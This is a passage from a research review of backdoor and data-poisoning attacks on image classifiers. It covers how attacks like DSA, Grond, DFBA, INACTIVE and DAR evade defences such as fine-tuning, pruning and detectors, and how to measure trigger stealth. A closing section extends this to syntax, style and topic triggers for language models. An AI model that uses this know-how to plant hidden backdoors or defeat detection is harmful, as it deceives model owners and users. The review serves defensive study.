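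A more practical advantage of the backdoor may be that it survives image processing. Riaz and Yu took pictures that had fooled the model, reduced their colour depth and then blurred them. This undid 80% of the ordinary adversarial attacks but only 0.05% of the backdoor attacks. Part of the difference may come from how they made the adversarial pictures. A search that stops as soon as the prediction changes produces a picture only just inside the target class, and a slight blur can push it back out.

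The weakened trigger was less robust to other changes. Its effect faded quickly under the stronger perturbations in the STRIP experiment, so STRIP missed it. An owner who routinely alters incoming pictures might therefore block the trigger without detecting the backdoor. The owner could also repair the model, which would leave the attacker searching an outdated copy. Riaz and Yu did not test pruning or fine-tuning.

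Tajalli and colleagues warn against treating a low success rate as evidence of stealth. Triggered pictures can look normal inside a network simply because it never learned the backdoor. Showing that a rare backdoor is both hidden and useful therefore requires comparing the network with a clean one, using the same trigger and search.

### Placing triggered pictures where clean ones are rare

Wang, Li and Wong (2026), in *DSA*, start from how a classifier should label a picture after training on poisoned data. Let p(x) be the density of clean pictures around x (how common they are), and let q(x) be the density of triggered pictures there. The poisoning rate is ρ, and c(x) is the probability that a clean picture x belongs to the target class t.

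Clean pictures make up a share 1 − ρ of the training set, and triggered ones make up ρ. The density of all training pictures around x is therefore

(1 − ρ)p(x) + ρq(x).

All the triggered pictures carry the label t, as does a share c(x) of the clean ones. Dividing the density of pictures labelled t by the total gives the probability of t after poisoning:

P(t | x) = [(1 − ρ)p(x)c(x) + ρq(x)] / [(1 − ρ)p(x) + ρq(x)].

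Only the ratio r = p(x)/q(x) matters, since we can divide the top and bottom by q(x):

P(t | x) = [(1 − ρ)rc(x) + ρ] / [(1 − ρ)r + ρ].

For example, suppose the poisoning rate is 5% and x would never belong to the target class without the attack, so c(x) = 0. The formula becomes 0.05 / (0.95r + 0.05).

| Clean-to-triggered density ratio r | Clean pictures near x for every 5 triggered ones | Probability of the target class |
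|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| 0.001 | 0.095 | 0.98 |

When the two densities are equal, the correctly labelled pictures outnumber the triggered ones by 19 to 1, and the backdoor fails. Where clean pictures are a thousand times rarer than triggered ones, the false labels determine the prediction. Clean accuracy survives because the same formula gives an ordinary picture with r = 100 a target-class probability of only 0.0005.

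DSA trains a generator that adds faint noise to each picture, with the aim of minimising

(1 − β) · (increase in the probability of t on clean pictures) + β · (1 − probability of t, averaged over triggered pictures),

where β sets the balance. A small extra term rewards triggered pictures that an ordinary clean network already assigns to t. Since the density ratio changes whenever the generator does, the method alternates between estimating the ratio and adjusting the generator. The attacker then adds the triggered pictures, with false labels, to the victim's data and has no control over training.

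### Does the placement protect the backdoor?

Wang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning on clean pictures cannot correct the network in regions that contain no clean pictures. They tested FST and two other forms of fine-tuning, FT-init and FE-tuning. FT-init resets the final layer and then continues training. The paper describes FE-tuning inconsistently, once as training everything except the final layer and once as training only that layer. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, with 5% of the training set poisoned.

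| Dataset | DSA, no repair | DSA after FE-tuning | DSA after FT-init | DSA after FST | Best of six other attacks after FST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 32.7 | 99.0 | 100 | 1.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 75.1 | 99.9 | 87.8 | 13.8 |
| GTSRB | 99.1 | 74.8 | 69.1 | 52.3 | 0.6 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 100 | 60.3 | 79.2 | 55.8 | 6.8 |

DSA's clean accuracy before repair was similar to that of the other attacks. At lower poisoning rates, DSA succeeded on at least 97.8% of pictures before repair, but its success rate after FST fell to 60.2% on CIFAR-10 and 31.5% on Tiny-ImageNet. The paper puts DSA's lead over the strongest other attack at 50 to 85 percentage points, but in its FST results the lead ranges from about 30 to almost 100.

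Results for the other repairs are more mixed. On traffic signs, with 5% of the images poisoned, ISSBA succeeded on 90.1% of images after FE-tuning and 88.4% after FT-init, both higher than DSA's rates. Like DSA, ISSBA gives each image its own trigger, but it does not try to control the density.

Pruning had almost no effect on DSA. On CIFAR-10, Fine-Pruning reduced its success rate only after removing nearly all the filters and ruining the classifier. RNP found practically no neurons to remove and left the success rate at 100%. Wang and colleagues call this "complete immunity", but they tested only these two methods, not ANP or CLP.

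They also did not test FT-SAM or I-BAU, although they say both defeat earlier attacks. FST is a less reliable substitute. It reduced Blend's success rate to 2.1% in their CIFAR-10 experiment but left it at 100% in the comparison by Xu, Koffas and colleagues, which used the same type of network and poisoning rate.

The density argument does not fully explain why DSA survives. A white square in the corner is also rare among clean pictures, so r is tiny for BadNets too, and the formula correctly predicts that BadNets will work. Yet FST cut BadNets' success rate on CIFAR-10 from 100% to 5.3%, so being far from clean pictures is not enough to protect a backdoor. One reason is that a network uses the same weights for all pictures, so fine-tuning on clean ones can change its answers on other pictures too.

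Some of the effect that survives defences may not come from a backdoor. The extra term in DSA's objective favours noise that already fools a clean network, and no repair can remove an effect that does not depend on poisoning. Wang and colleagues do not report how often DSA's triggers fool a clean network. This effect can account for most of a trigger's success, as it did for COMBAT's initial triggers, which succeeded almost as often without poisoning as with it.

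An experiment with weaker networks fits this explanation. When Wang and colleagues designed the trigger with progressively smaller clean networks, attack success stayed above 99% before repair, but after FE-tuning it fell from 78.7% to 12.9%. A better clean network may produce noise that transfers better to the repaired victim. Wang and colleagues instead think the weaker networks tie the backdoor to limited features that are easier to disrupt.

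### Sparse regions and latent hiding

DSA seems to contradict latent hiding, which places triggered images among clean ones. A detector that looks for outliers or a second cluster should find triggered images that lie where clean ones are rare. If they lie among clean images instead, Wang and colleagues' argument implies that fine-tuning should easily correct them.

Part of the conflict disappears because dense surroundings are a problem for the attacker only when the nearby clean pictures belong to classes other than the target. Attacks such as the Wasserstein Backdoor give a triggered ship features like those of genuine aeroplanes, the target class. If we apply the formula to features instead of pictures, c is close to 1 in that region, so the probability of the target class is close to 1 whatever the density ratio. Fine-tuning on clean aeroplanes would reinforce the label there. To remove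 the backdoor, a repair has to stop the network from giving the ship those features.

Images with Grond's trigger mix with the target class in the network's feature space, and Adversarial Backdoor Injection increases this mixing. Grond still survived the defences FST and FT-SAM, so a backdoor does not need an isolated region of feature space to survive.

Wang and colleagues describe their goal in terms of the network's features, but their method estimates density over pictures. A picture with unusual noise may be rare among pictures but still have the features of an ordinary aeroplane. The objective therefore does not control whether DSA's triggered pictures stand out in the features, which depends on what the victim's network learns.

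The experiments on DSA don't show whether the network keeps the features of triggered pictures separate from those of clean ones. They tested the attack against Neural Cleanse, STRIP, heatmaps and SampDetox, which perturbs pictures to remove the effect of poison. SampDetox reduced DSA's success rate on CIFAR-10 to 17.0%, and that of the next most resistant attack to 7.6%. None of these methods looks for separate groups of features, but Activation Clustering, Spectral Signatures, SCAn and SPECTRE do. With 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, triggered pictures make up about a third of the target class, so those four detectors would have a large second group to find if the network does keep the two apart.

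## Is a trigger that is hidden in one respect hidden in the others?

Papers on new triggers usually support claims of stealth with one kind of evidence, such as a test with human viewers, overlapping features or survival after pruning. Tajalli and colleagues tested whether an attack that does well on one of these also does well on the others. They measured ten attacks under one protocol and looked for footprints (measurable differences between clean and backdoored behaviour) in the image, the features and the weights.

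The ten attacks are BadNets, Blend, WaNet, BppAttack, Adap-Patch, Adap-Blend, Narcissus, Grond, DFST and DFBA. DFBA edits a trained network without any training data, and runs the backdoor through a single channel in each layer. The study covers four datasets and three architectures, but only ResNet18 has results for all ten attacks. The other nine attacks, at two poisoning rates on four datasets, give 72 ResNet18 networks. DFBA, which has no poisoning rate, adds four more, for a total of 76.

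### How to measure a footprint

For the picture, a common measure is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / average squared change of a pixel).

A higher PSNR means a smaller change, and each drop of 10 decibels means that the average squared change is ten times larger. For example, BppAttack turns the row 10, 20, 40, 80 into 8, 16, 41, 82. The changes are 2, 4, 1 and 2, and their squares average 6.25, which gives a PSNR of 40.2 decibels. On real CIFAR-10 pictures, its PSNR was 40.5 decibels.

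PSNR weights every pixel equally, although people notice some changes more than others. LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares the features that a separate, pretrained network computes for the two pictures, and is 0 if they are identical. On CIFAR-10, WaNet had a much better PSNR than BadNets (31.5 against 25.8) but almost the same LPIPS (0.0043 against 0.0044).

For the features, Tajalli and colleagues use the silhouette score. Let a be a picture's average distance from the rest of its own group, and b its average distance from the other group. The picture's silhouette value is

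(b − a) / (the larger of a and b),

and the score is the average over all pictures. With a = 2 and b = 5, the value is 0.6. The groups here are clean and poisoned training pictures. The distances come from t-SNE, a method that draws the features as points on a flat map and keeps similar pictures together but distorts distances.

Their other feature measure is the sliced Wasserstein distance that Doan and colleagues used as a penalty in the Wasserstein Backdoor. It compares clean and triggered features along the directions of the output layer. Doan and colleagues found in tests that repeated estimates of this distance varied much less than estimates that used random directions.

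For the weights, the study uses two measures from research on pruning. Trigger-activated change (TAC) is how much the trigger changes a channel's output, and UCLC is an upper bound on how strongly the channel amplifies a change in the picture. UCLC can be computed from the weights alone, but the other measures need clean pictures and either the trigger or the poisoned samples, so they are more useful to researchers who planted the backdoor themselves than to defenders looking for one.

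### Two blind spots

A silhouette score can make poisoned pictures look hidden when they are not. Suppose the clean pictures of the target class lie near 0 on a line, the poisoned cats near −10 and the poisoned ships near +10. A poisoned cat is about 10 from the clean pictures. Its average distance from the other poisoned pictures is also about 10, because half are cats close by and half are ships about 20 away. Its silhouette value is therefore about 0, as if the groups overlapped, although no poisoned picture lies near a clean one.

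Tajalli and colleagues introduce the class-specific Davies–Bouldin index (CDBI) for such cases. It compares the clean target-class pictures with the poisoned pictures from one source class at a time:

(spread of the clean group + spread of the poisoned group) / distance between their centres.

The spread is the average distance of a group's members from its centre, and CDBI is the average of the source classes' values. If every group in the example has a spread of 1, the value for both cats and ships is (1 + 1) / 10 = 0.2. If the centres were 1 apart, it would be 2. A higher CDBI means more overlap and so a smaller footprint.

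WaNet's poisoned pictures split into subgroups by source class. With 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, WaNet had a silhouette score of 0.382, clearly lower than the scores of BadNets, Blend, BppAttack and DFST. Its CDBI of 0.641 was third best of the five and almost the same as BppAttack's 0.640. Tajalli and colleagues write that the silhouette score can penalise an attack for such subgroups, but here the subgroups seem to have made WaNet look better hidden than it was.

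CDBI also depends on whether it is computed on a t-SNE map or on the original features. The two rankings of attacks agreed only moderately, with rank correlations of 0.52 on CIFAR-10 and 0.53 on CIFAR-100. A CDBI value is therefore useful only for comparing attacks on the same kind of map.

The other new measure corrects a problem with TAC. A trigger that alters the whole picture changes the activations of any network, including one with no backdoor. The TAC–UCLC product (TUP) divides this effect out:

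TUP = (TAC in the backdoored network / TAC in a clean network) × UCLC.

If the trigger changes a channel's output by 12 in the backdoored network and by 3 in a clean one, the ratio is 4, and multiplying it by a UCLC of 2 gives a TUP of 8. If the clean network's output also changed by 12, the TUP would be only 2. The reported TUP is the average over the channels of the last convolutional layer. On CIFAR-10 with 5% of the data poisoned, DFST had a higher TAC than BadNets (6.41 against 3.90) but a much lower TUP (3.70 against 16.2). Much of DFST's effect on the activations probably comes from the change of style and would also occur in a clean network.

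Tajalli and colleagues multiply by UCLC to single out channels that both respond to the trigger and influence the prediction. However, UCLC as Zheng and colleagues defined it covers only the path from the image to the channel, while a channel's influence on the prediction depends on the later layers.

Averaging over channels can also hide a backdoor that uses only one channel. On CIFAR-10, DFBA had by far the highest UCLC (17.8) and TAC (413) of the ten attacks, but its TUP (10.2) was lower than BadNets's.

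### Which attacks left the smallest footprints?

The measures have different units, so Tajalli and colleagues ranked the networks within each dataset from 0 (smallest footprint) to 1 (largest), then averaged the ranks for each attack.

| Attack | Picture | Features | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Blend | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| WaNet | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| BppAttack | **0.15** | 0.67 | 0.70 |
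| Adap-Patch | 0.57 | **0.23** | 0.52 |
| Adap-Blend | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Narcissus | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Grond | 0.42 | 0.33 | **0.19** |
| DFST | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| DFBA | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

BppAttack left the smallest footprint in the image but the second-largest in the weights. Adap-Patch left the smallest footprint in the features, and Grond left the smallest in the weights.

Xu, Koffas and colleagues suggested that attacks with invisible triggers can be more noticeable in the features than attacks with visible ones. In these figures, the invisible-trigger attacks WaNet and BppAttack scored 0.56 and 0.67 for features, compared with 0.59 and 0.70 for the visible-trigger attacks Blend and BadNets. This supports only the weaker claim that making the trigger invisible had little effect on how noticeable the attack was in the features.

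Xu, Koffas and colleagues designed Grond to be hidden in all three respects, and Abad and colleagues cite it as achieving this. Its ranks are the most balanced of the ten attacks, but they only compare it with the other nine and do not show whether a defender would detect it. Grond leads in the weights, but its training resets channels with a high UCLC. Its UCLC on CIFAR-10 was 3.60, well below the 6.09 of a clean network, and a defender who knew the usual range might find such a low value suspicious.

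### A feature-space trigger can stand out in the features

DFST has a feature-space trigger, a visual style, but its features were no better hidden than those of BadNets, a patch attack. With 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the silhouette score was 0.519 for DFST and 0.507 for BadNets, a difference that could be due to chance variation between training runs. The gap was much larger on Tiny-ImageNet, where DFST scored 0.485 and BadNets scored 0.295.

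The "feature space" in DFST's name describes its trigger. DFST does not use latent hiding, so its training does not pull the features of a ship picture in the sunrise style towards those of genuine target-class pictures.

The style is also conspicuous in the picture. DFST's PSNR on CIFAR-10 was 14.0, compared with 25.8 for BadNets, which means that its average squared change was about 15 times larger. The order was the same under LPIPS, at 0.165 for DFST and 0.0044 for BadNets. But the BadNets patch changed some pixel values by 81% of the brightness range, compared with at most 49% for DFST, so reporting only the largest change could make the style look like the fainter trigger.

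### Do footprints rise and fall together?

Tajalli and colleagues computed rank correlations across the 76 networks to see how far the measures agree. The correlation is 1 if two measures rank the networks in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite and 0 if they are unrelated. The table averages these correlations over pairs of measures, with every measure oriented so that a larger value means a larger footprint.

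| Measures compared | Within each dataset | All datasets together | 95% interval for all datasets together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture and picture | +0.69 | +0.66 | 0.43 to 0.80 |
| Features and features | +0.61 | +0.57 | 0.42 to 0.65 |
| Weights and weights | +0.50 | +0.27 | −0.04 to 0.52 |
| Picture and features | −0.09 | −0.11 | −0.41 to 0.24 |
| Picture and weights | −0.28 | −0.24 | −0.41 to 0.07 |
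| Features and weights | +0.42 | +0.35 | 0.20 to 0.49 |

How well a trigger is hidden in the image therefore predicts almost nothing about how well it is hidden in the features. The moderate correlation between the feature and weight measurements makes sense, since both depend on what the network has learned, but it is too weak for one measurement to replace the other.

The negative correlation between picture and weights suggests that fainter triggers leave larger traces in the weights. This fits the conjecture by Xu, Koffas and colleagues that a network has to amplify a faint trigger more strongly. But the interval includes zero, and part of the correlation may come from how TUP is calculated, which involves dividing by the clean network's response to the trigger. A larger trigger usually increases that response, which tends to lower TUP regardless of the backdoor. The strongest relation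 between a picture measure and a weight measure was indeed between the total change to the pixels and TUP.

Even the TAC and UCLC scores for how well the attacks were hidden were almost uncorrelated (0.05 across all datasets). Zheng and colleagues had found a strong relation between the two measures, but they compared channels within a single BadNets network. The channels that respond most to a trigger can have the highest UCLC in their network even if that network's UCLC is no higher than that of other networks. Both measures also varied by about 17% when Tajalli and colleagues retrained four of the attacks with different random seeds, so a single value can be misleading.

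One study tested whether the size of the change a backdoor attack makes to the images, features or weights affects how well defences work. It ran ten defences on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette and adjusted the results for the dataset and the original attack success rate. A small change in one of these places was associated mainly with evading the defences that examine that place. No single measure of change predicted the outcome for all ten defences.

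### Why failed attacks look stealthy

If a network never learned the backdoor, the trigger has little effect on its features. A picture of a ship with the trigger added keeps the features of a ship, and no channel responds strongly to the trigger, so several measures of the trigger's footprint are close to zero. With 5% of Imagenette poisoned, BppAttack succeeded on 73.6% of triggered pictures, with a Wasserstein distance of 1.34 and a TAC of 59.2. With 0.3% poisoned, it succeeded on 1.02%, and the two measures fell to 0.040 and 0.394.

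The silhouette score fell less, from 0.607 to 0.227. Unlike the Wasserstein distance, it uses the poisoned training images. If the network does not respond to the trigger, a mislabeled ship may still have the features of a ship, which lie apart from those of the target class.

A partly learned backdoor also has a lower TUP. When Tajalli and colleagues trained WaNet on CIFAR-10 with five different seeds, the attack's success rate ranged from 63.6% to 99.8%. The TUP was 5.5 and 6.6 in the two runs with the lowest success rates, and between 8.9 and 9.6 in the others.

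Excluding networks with an attack success rate below 60% left 61 of the 76 networks, and raising the cut-off to 80% left 51. When the rankings were repeated on each of these smaller sets, BppAttack still came first for the picture, Adap-Patch for the features and Grond for the weights.

At the 80% cut-off, however, Adap-Patch and Grond each had only one network left, both trained on CIFAR-10. Tajalli and colleagues retrained each network 14 times and compared all the runs with 28 networks backdoored with BadNets, Blend, WaNet or BppAttack. In every run, Adap-Patch had a lower silhouette score and a higher CDBI than all 28, and Grond had a lower UCLC and TUP. But Adap-Patch's Wasserstein distances and Grond's TAC values overlapped with those of the comparison networks.

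These comparisons leave out Narcissus, which arguably leaves the smallest trace in the features. The table shows Narcissus and Adap-Patch on CIFAR-10 with 0.3% of the training set poisoned, the setting used for the one remaining Adap-Patch network.

| | ASR | Silhouette score | CDBI | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adap-Patch | 92.2% | 0.050 | 3.42 | 1.91 |
| Narcissus | 98.9% | −0.007 | 5.92 | 1.90 |

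Narcissus did at least slightly better on every measure. Adap-Patch still ranks first at the 80% cut-off because the ranking averages over all the remaining networks, and Narcissus has four others, including one with a silhouette score of 0.491. A fairer comparison would use only datasets and poisoning rates for which both attacks work.

### What the ten attacks leave out

WaNet, BppAttack and DFST change each picture differently, so the study covers some sample-specific triggers. It doesn't include ISSBA or Input-Aware, which use a trained network to make a separate pattern for each picture.

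The silhouette scores from Qi and colleagues, which put both attacks slightly below BadNets, cannot fill this gap. They scored BadNets at 0.47 on CIFAR-10, while Tajalli and colleagues measured 0.36 with the same number of poisoned images but a different network and a t-SNE map. This difference is larger than the one Qi and colleagues found between ISSBA and BadNets.

We know even less about the weights. Pruning easily removed Input-Aware from small CIFAR-10 networks, which suggests that a few prominent channels carried the backdoor, but it largely failed on a newer architecture with larger images. Measuring TAC, UCLC and TUP under the same protocol would show whether a network needs more channels to detect a trigger made for one image. For Input-Aware, it would also help to measure TAC with triggers generated for other images. Channels that respond to any generated pattern would have high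 TAC in both measurements, while channels that respond only to a matching trigger would have high TAC only in the original one.

The study also omits attacks that penalise differences in the features during training. The Wasserstein Backdoor combines such a penalty with faint noise, so it might change both the picture and the features only slightly.

### What should an evaluation of a new trigger report?

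Abad and colleagues found that only 9 of 183 defence papers reported how stealthy the attacks they tested were. They recommend testing defences on attacks that are hidden in different ways, including in the frequency domain, which describes a picture by its repeating patterns. Tajalli and colleagues took no measurements in that domain.

The table combines the recommendations of Tajalli and colleagues with checks that follow from their results and from the earlier experiments on ISSBA and COMBAT.

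| What to report | Reason |
|---|---|
| The attacker's access, the poisoning rate, BA and ASR for every network measured | A failed backdoor can look well hidden |
| A pixel measure and a perceptual measure, for both training and test triggers | Adap-Patch's PSNR on CIFAR-10 was 28.7 in training and 18.2 at test time |
| An overall separation score and a class-by-class score such as CDBI, with the method used to map the features | Poisoned pictures may split into subgroups |
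| Both TAC and UCLC, with the layers examined and the values for a clean network | The two can rank attacks differently, and a value can be unusually low |
| Results for several random seeds | WaNet's ASR varied by 36 percentage points |
| For a sample-specific trigger, the success rate of borrowed triggers | Triggers that look different may work like a single pattern |
| For an optimised trigger, its success rate on a clean network | Some of the effect may not come from a backdoor |

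Tajalli and colleagues warn that attackers can optimise against any fixed set of measures. An evaluation should therefore include a measure that the attacker did not optimise against, such as TAC for Grond or the silhouette score for the Wasserstein Backdoor.

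## Do the results hold for other architectures and kinds of model?

Most experiments so far used convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small filters that compare neighbouring pixels. A slight warp or a reduction in colours changes those comparisons, so a network that works differently might not learn such triggers as easily.

### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers and learns how the patches relate to one another. Tajalli and colleagues ran most of their attacks on ViT-Small, a small vision transformer, as well as on two convolutional networks. The table gives attack success rates in per cent on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the training set poisoned.

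| Attack | ResNet18 | VGG16 | ViT-Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Blend | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Narcissus | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Grond | 92.9 | 85.0 | 100 |
| Adap-Blend | 53.9 | 64.6 | 83.5 |
| WaNet | 98.5 | 99.4 | 22.1 |
| BppAttack | 99.8 | 59.5 | 3.5 |

The attacks that use a fixed pattern, or pieces of one, worked about as well or better on the transformer. WaNet and BppAttack, the only two in the table that change each picture differently, mostly failed. BppAttack's 3.5% success rate is little more than the 2.3% or so of pictures that its network, with a clean accuracy of 79.3%, could be expected to put into the target class by ordinary mistakes.

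The transformer was also a poor classifier, scoring 80.6% without any attack, compared with 94.7% for ResNet18 and 93.5% for VGG16. Tajalli and colleagues trained all three from scratch on CIFAR-10, and transformers usually need far more data or pretraining. A network that has not learned fine image detail may also fail to detect a slight warp.

Faintness alone does not explain the failures, because Grond's trigger changes the pixels about as much as WaNet's (a PSNR of 30.7 decibels compared with 31.5) and succeeded every time. But Grond's pattern has the advantage of resembling the target class.

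WaNet's counterexamples, the pictures with disturbed warps and correct labels, could also be responsible. They usually outnumber the properly triggered pictures two to one, so if the transformer cannot distinguish the two kinds, it does best by predicting the correct label for any warped picture. Tajalli and colleagues did not test this by training the transformer on warped pictures without the counterexamples. They also ran each attack only once on the transformer, though even WaNet's worst run on ResNet18 was far above 22.1%.

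The measurements of stealth carry over only partly to other architectures. Tajalli and colleagues ranked eight attacks by their footprint in the features and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was 0.73 between the two convolutional networks but 0.35 between ResNet18 and the transformer. They could not use TAC and UCLC to measure the transformer's weights because both are defined for convolutional channels.

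### Mixture-of-experts models

Larger transformers can learn a warp, given enough poisoned pictures. *BadPatches* (te Lintelo, Chan and Picek, 2025) found this by attacking four vision mixture-of-experts models. Such a model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that assigns patches of the picture to them. Many such models save computing time by discarding patches that the router scores as unimportant.

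Three of the four models are transformers that start from pretrained weights, and the fourth, pMoE, is a convolutional network trained from scratch. The attacker controls only the data. The triggers are a black square in the corner, a faint Hello Kitty image and a WaNet warp at half its usual strength. The table shows attack success rates in per cent.

| Model | Square, 0.1% poisoned | Blend, 0.1% | Warp, 0.1% | Warp, 5% | Warp in selected patches, 0.1% |
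|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-MoE | 63.6 | 70.1 | 2.4 | 82.1 | 41.3 |
| E³ | 87.4 | 90.2 | 7.8 | 88.2 | 54.2 |
| ViMoE | 45.2 | 62.1 | 4.2 | 84.5 | 47.4 |
| pMoE | 76.3 | 42.3 | 9.1 | 91.2 | 19.1 |

With 5% of the training data poisoned, the ordinary square and blend triggers succeeded at least 97.5% of the time on every model, so the warp was again the weakest trigger, but it did far better than on ViT-Small. Pretraining and larger images may explain the difference, which would fit the suspicion that ViT-Small was undertrained.

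te Lintelo and colleagues blame the router for the poor results at low poisoning rates. A trigger may lie in a patch that the router discards, or the patch boundaries may cut it into pieces that go to different experts. Discarding cannot be the main reason, because ViMoE keeps every patch and still had the lowest success rate for the square and the second lowest for the warp. The evidence for fragmentation is better. When they divided V-MoE's pictures into 16 large patches instead of 576 small ones, the warp's success rate at 0.1% rose from 2.4% to 23.5%, and the square's from 63.6% to 81.5%.

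Their own method puts a small, complete copy of the trigger inside each of the patches that stand out most from the background, because the router tends to keep those patches. The last column of the table shows the gain for the warp. At 5%, this version succeeded at least 98.6% of the time on all four models. The method also makes the square sample-specific in a limited sense, because its position depends on the image's content.

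Fine-Pruning was tested on V-MoE only with the square trigger, and the results were mixed. Removing up to 30% of the neurons in the experts barely changed the attack success rate. Five epochs of fine-tuning afterwards reduced it to about 4% for the ordinary square, but only to between 31% and 35% for the square in selected patches. The selected-patch attack had started at 93.3%, compared with 63.6% for the ordinary square, so part of the gap may come from how well the network had learned each backdoor.

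### Encoders trained without labels

Self-supervised learning uses unlabeled pictures to train an encoder, a network that turns a picture into a list of features. A user then trains a small classifier on those features for a particular task. An attacker who supplies the encoder can plant a backdoor that the user's classifier inherits.

A common training method is contrastive learning. The trainer makes two altered copies of each picture, for example by cropping one and turning the other grey, and adjusts the encoder F to maximise

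similarity(F(A₁(x)), F(A₂(x))),

where A₁ and A₂ are the two alterations. The encoder thereby learns to ignore such changes.

Some self-supervised encoders are trained to give altered copies of a picture the same features, which is a problem for faint triggers. If the encoder does this perfectly and the trigger is one of the alterations, a triggered ship has the features of a ship and a triggered dog has those of a dog, so no classifier built on the features can send both to the target class. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning*. They argue that real encoders also ignore changes that merely resemble the training alterations, and that most invisible triggers are changes of this kind. In their test, a network trained this way struggled to tell WaNet's warped pictures from ordinary altered ones.

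To measure the effect, they used BadEncoder, an existing attack that retrains a clean encoder until triggered pictures have the features of a few reference pictures from the target class. They replaced BadEncoder's visible patch with other triggers and averaged the results over six combinations of training data and task.

| Trigger | Average attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| WaNet warp | 10.9 |
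| Instagram filter (Xpro2) | 21.5 |
| Instagram filter (Kelvin) | 25.9 |
| Visible patch, in a newer attack called DRUPE | 96.9 |
| Zhang and colleagues' trigger | 99.1 |

ISSBA did no better than WaNet's warp, averaging 11.0% on an encoder trained on ImageNet. These figures may overstate the effect, because WaNet's 10.3% on the CIFAR-10 task is about what a classifier with no backdoor would score if the test included target-class pictures.

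Zhang and colleagues call their own attack INACTIVE. A generator network adds the trigger, and it trains to minimise

visible change − α · (colour distance from altered pictures) − β · (similarity to the target's features),

where α and β are positive weights. The new part is the middle term. It compares the triggered picture with a copy altered as in the encoder's original training, and rewards differences in hue, saturation and brightness. The trigger therefore moves away from the changes that the encoder has learned to ignore, while the first term keeps it hard to see. The encoder trains in alternation with the generator, under a penalty for changing the features of clean pictures. Average accuracy on clean pictures was 73.1%, practically the same as without an attack.

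The comparison with WaNet does not show how much the colour term contributes, because INACTIVE's generator also adapts to the encoder during training, while WaNet's warp is fixed. The warp in this experiment had a PSNR of 14.2 decibels on CIFAR-10, compared with the 31.5 Tajalli and colleagues measured for theirs, so it changed the pictures far more and still failed. That could strengthen the argument, or it could mean the implementation differed from the original.

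INACTIVE requires a supply-chain attacker who knows which image augmentations were used to train the encoder. The Beatrix detector flagged only 5 of 1,000 inputs with INACTIVE's trigger across two encoders, compared with 957 of 1,000 for BadEncoder, which uses a visible patch. Like LIRA's, INACTIVE's training objective doesn't reward varied triggers, so the generator may apply much the same colour shift to every image.

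### Copying a model with clean data

A backdoored encoder keeps its weights when a user builds on it. In knowledge distillation, the user instead trains a new network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. If the user runs the teacher only on clean pictures, its outputs contain little information about the trigger.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, confirmed this on ImageNet with two teacher-student pairs of networks. BadNets, Blend, WaNet and an attack that adds reflections succeeded on at least 96% of pictures in every teacher and on less than 1% in every student. WaNet gives each picture its own pixel change, but this did not help the backdoor carry over to the student. Its success rate fell from 99.98% to 0.09% in one pair and from 98.3% to 0.6% in the other.

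A backdoor can survive if clean pictures already contain its trigger. Discover-and-Relabel (DAR), an attack by Lee and colleagues, starts by searching the training data for a property that many pictures nearly share. One version uses the colours of a 4 × 4 square in the corner. The other uses the picture's low frequencies (its broad areas of light, dark and colour), which are a feature-space trigger. The attacker gives the target label to the 3% to 5% of pictures closest to a chosen example and trains the teacher on them without changing any pixels. To activate the backdoor, the attacker copies the example's corner or low frequencies into another picture.

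The backdoor passes to the student because some of the user's clean pictures have the property that triggers it, and the teacher assigns them to the target class. Attack success in the students was 96.7% and 99.0% for the low frequencies, and 96.2% and 94.8% for the corner. The backdoor also passed from a ResNet50 to DeiT-Tiny, a small transformer, with success rates of 96.2% and 88.4%.

The relabelled pictures that produced these rates also lowered the ResNet50 teacher's accuracy, from 76.7% to 74.6% for the low frequencies and to 73.1% for the corner, whereas WaNet lowered it by only half a percentage point. A buyer who knew what accuracy to expect might notice the larger drops.

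Lee and colleagues also found that when the user distilled the teacher with pictures from 50 classes, the backdoor survived only if the target was among them. They explain that leaving out the target removes the examples that carry the backdoor. But pictures from other classes can have the property too, and the teacher would still label them as the target. A simpler explanation may be that the student has only 50 labels to choose from, and the target is not one of them.

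A backdoor that survives distillation may not survive fine-tuning, which, unlike distillation, starts from the old weights. On the ResNet50, fine-tuning with 1% of the data reduced WaNet's success rate to 0.0% but left Blend at 99.9% and the low-frequency version of DAR at 99.8%. On a ResNet18, the success rate of low-frequency DAR fell to 3.0%, though fine-tuning also cut clean accuracy from 68.2% to 54.7%.

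### Syntax, style and topic as triggers in text

For a language model, the closest thing to a patch is a fixed word or phrase inserted into the text, so T(x) is the phrase followed by x. The counterpart of a feature-space trigger is a property of the whole passage, such as its grammar, writing style or topic.

Syntactic triggers date from 2021, and *From Poisoned to Aware* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lists them among the established kinds. The attacker rewrites the poisoned sentences so that they share a grammatical pattern. If the pattern is an opening clause that starts with "when", "The film bored me" could become "When I watched the film, it bored me". A style attack rewrites the text in, say, biblical English. In both cases, T is a paraphrasing model, much as DFST's T is a network that adds a sunrise. A topic trigger needs no T, because an attacker can write about the topic directly.

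The shortcut problem from image styles should appear in text too. Sentences built on the "when" pattern all contain the word "when", and biblical English often uses "thou" and "unto". A model could learn to respond to these words rather than to the sentence pattern or style.

### How far does a trained phrase generalise?

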